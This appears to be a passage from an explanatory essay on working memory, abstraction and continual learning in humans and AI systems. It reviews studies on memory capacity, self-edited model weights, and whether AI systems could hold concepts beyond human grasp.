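A model's weights and external files may suit different kinds of knowledge. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Georgia Tech invented news events for the years 2030 to 2035 and trained models on them. One model, Gemma 3, then answered 79 percent of questions correctly, compared with 54 percent with a rival method. The advantage was greatest on questions that connected several events. But the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and an ordinary database search did better.

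A system might also edit its weights directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent in the best of eight sessions. In five sessions it withdrew its edit, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Nobody is known to have replicated the result.

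If any of these methods for lasting learning became reliable in large systems, one copy of a system could spend a month learning a job, and what it learned could then be transferred to every other copy. This is still a forecast, and the same process would also spread anything the first copy had learned wrongly.

### Whether human working memory is "set tragically low"

In an August 2019 Alignment Forum post, *Is there a simple parameter that controls human working memory capacity*, a user called Liron asked whether it "has been set tragically low". Liron reasoned that the brain must hold the contents of working memory in some structure, so one can imagine a brain with more copies of that structure. Evolution may have stopped at a size that was good enough for our ancestors. To illustrate the effect of limited working memory, Liron gave the example of a hundred-word sentence that introduces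 a new concept, which is harder to follow than a longer, gentler explanation.

A larger working memory would probably bring broad gains. People who have more of it tend to reason better, and by Halford and colleagues' count, someone who could relate six variables at once could directly grasp some relations that others have to split up. But neither point shows that a single parameter controls the limit. More slots would help if working memory consists of slots, but if the limit comes from interference, the extra slots would fill with items that the person confuses with one another.

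Nurisso and colleagues' formula illustrates a trade-off between holding more items in memory and judging similarity. Suppose a mind treats a quarter of all possible things as similar to any given one. It can correctly identify an item 68 percent of the time with four items in memory, but only 45 percent of the time with eight. Doubling the number of items would therefore raise the average number it could identify only from 2.7 to 3.6. To keep its accuracy at 68 percent with eight items, it would have to treat only about 11 percent of things as similar, and its score on the similarity test with two items would then fall from 69 to 60 percent. These figures come from a simplified model, so they don't predict what would happen in a brain.

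In Frankland and colleagues' account, the length of the codes comes closest to Liron's simple parameter, since longer codes would reduce both losses. A data centre can supply the energy for longer codes more easily than a brain can, and Bostrom notes that transistors are more reliable than neurons, so the trade-off may restrict machines less than it restricts people.

Using a larger workspace also takes more work. Four items form 6 pairs and can go in 24 orders, while eight form 28 pairs and can go in 40,320 orders. If a mind's capacity doubled from four items to eight, comparing every pair would take nearly five times as much work, and trying every order would take 1,680 times as much.

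Another worry is that a learner with more memory has less reason to abstract. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested this with small transformers that learned from 10 million words, about as many as a child hears in the first two to five years. They made the models' memory of each word fade as more words followed. Models whose memory began to fade immediately learned worse than models with perfect memory. But models that kept the latest three to seven words intact predicted text and scored on grammar tests better than those with perfect memory.

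The result shows that weaker memory can help a learner, but the reason is uncertain. The models may have learned more general patterns because they could not rely on exact wording, or they may have benefited from concentrating on nearby words, which tend to be the most relevant. The restriction concerned how far back a model had clear access to earlier text, not how many items it could relate. In a related experiment mentioned by Thamma and Heilbron, Mita and colleagues relaxed a strict memory limit during training. Grammar improved mostly late in training, after the limit had become much looser. If that holds for larger models, developers could start training with a narrow memory and widen it later.

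Larger long-term storage may also reduce the need for abstraction. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), small models that could not memorise their arithmetic examples learned rules that worked on new ones, while larger models tended to memorise. But large models can still learn abstractions. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) cites many studies in which language models learned grammatical patterns that hold across different words. In Li and Webb's experiments, networks learned to use variables when their training was varied enough. More memory removes the need to abstract only when a learner can memorise everything it will need, which an agent facing unfamiliar tasks cannot do.

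A larger working memory would probably help with problems that require relating many things at once, if the system could also keep those things distinct. Adding storage alone would be less likely to help people or machines.

### What each position predicts

The four positions on the core of general intelligence imply different answers about which changes would most improve AI systems. For each position, the table gives a forecast that follows from it and a result that would count against it.

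| Position | Forecast for more capable systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction and analogy are the core | Better general concepts will improve performance on new tasks, while a larger workspace alone will add little | Enlarging the workspace, without changing the concepts, brings large gains on many kinds of new task |
| Working memory and attention control are the core | Systems that can relate more items, or resist distraction better, will reason better on almost everything | Systems come to track many more items but reason no better |
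| Abstraction and narrow working memory are inseparable | At a given size and precision, systems that generalise better will confuse more of the similar items they process at once | Well-trained networks of the same size and precision generalise better with no loss of capacity |
| There is no single core | Abilities will stay uneven, and fixing one weakness will leave most others in place | Improving one internal process improves every kind of reasoning by a similar amount |

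Improvements in AI systems do not help decide between these forecasts, because developers change the size, data, training and tools of their models together. A better test would change one thing inside a single model. Gong improved models' performance on N-back by halving the information about competing letters. Researchers could make the equivalent change while a model works on analogy puzzles that it often gets wrong. If the model then tracked the items better but found no more of the rules, that would be evidence against the working-memory position. If it solved many more puzzles with the same concepts, the result would count more against the abstraction position.

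### Concepts that people cannot hold in mind

If an AI system had a much larger workspace, it might use concepts too complicated for a person to hold in mind. Suppose it predicts whether a metal part will crack from six properties, and the effect of each depends on all the others. Halford and colleagues' limit of about four variables suggests that nobody could consider the whole relation in one step. Even if each property could only be high or low, there would be 64 combinations. A person could look up any of them in a chart without understanding how the six properties interact.

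But people can sometimes understand a relation among many things. A person can tell whether an even number of switches are on by counting them, however many there are. If three of the six properties always acted together, an engineer could learn them as one chunk and would have only four things to relate. A concept is out of reach only if people can't regroup its parts or work through it in steps without losing what makes it useful.

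Strange behaviour is weak evidence that an AI system has concepts that people lack. Griffiths mentions that Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they could not identify a goal behind them. He explains that the systems choose moves likely to bring a small advantage many steps later. A program could find such a move by searching through many positions, without any such concept. Similarly, some rules that AI systems proposed for grid puzzles relied on the numbers that represented colours. People would not have thought of those rules but could easily understand them once they were written down.

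To get better evidence, researchers would first find a pattern of activity inside the model that predicts its answers on new cases, which would make it unlikely that the model had merely memorised exceptions. They would then alter the pattern and check that the answers changed as expected, as Yang and colleagues did for the variables in Llama3-70B. Finally, they would try to teach people the concept, with names, diagrams and plenty of practice. If people still failed to learn it, and every simpler version they could learn made worse predictions, the concept would probably be beyond them. This last step is the hardest, because poor teaching could also explain the failure.

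Researchers may also overlook such concepts. The method that revealed the workspace in Claude can find only concepts with a single-token name, and a concept that no person has held is unlikely to have one. Sotala cites evidence that people think of non-human minds as if they were human, even when told not to. Researchers might therefore label an unfamiliar pattern with the nearest human concept and miss the difference.

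Some differences may be in speed rather than in what people can understand. Sotala describes a proposal for a sense adapted to computer code, which would make it as easy to recognise that two different programs carry out the same procedure as it is for people to see that a blue object is still blue under yellow light. Programmers can already work this out for short programs, but it takes them time. People may also be able to check a result that they could not have found. Anyone can confirm a 20-move solution to a Rubik's cube by making the moves, even without understanding why each one is there. But to check the forecast about the metal part, people would have to wait and see whether the part cracked.
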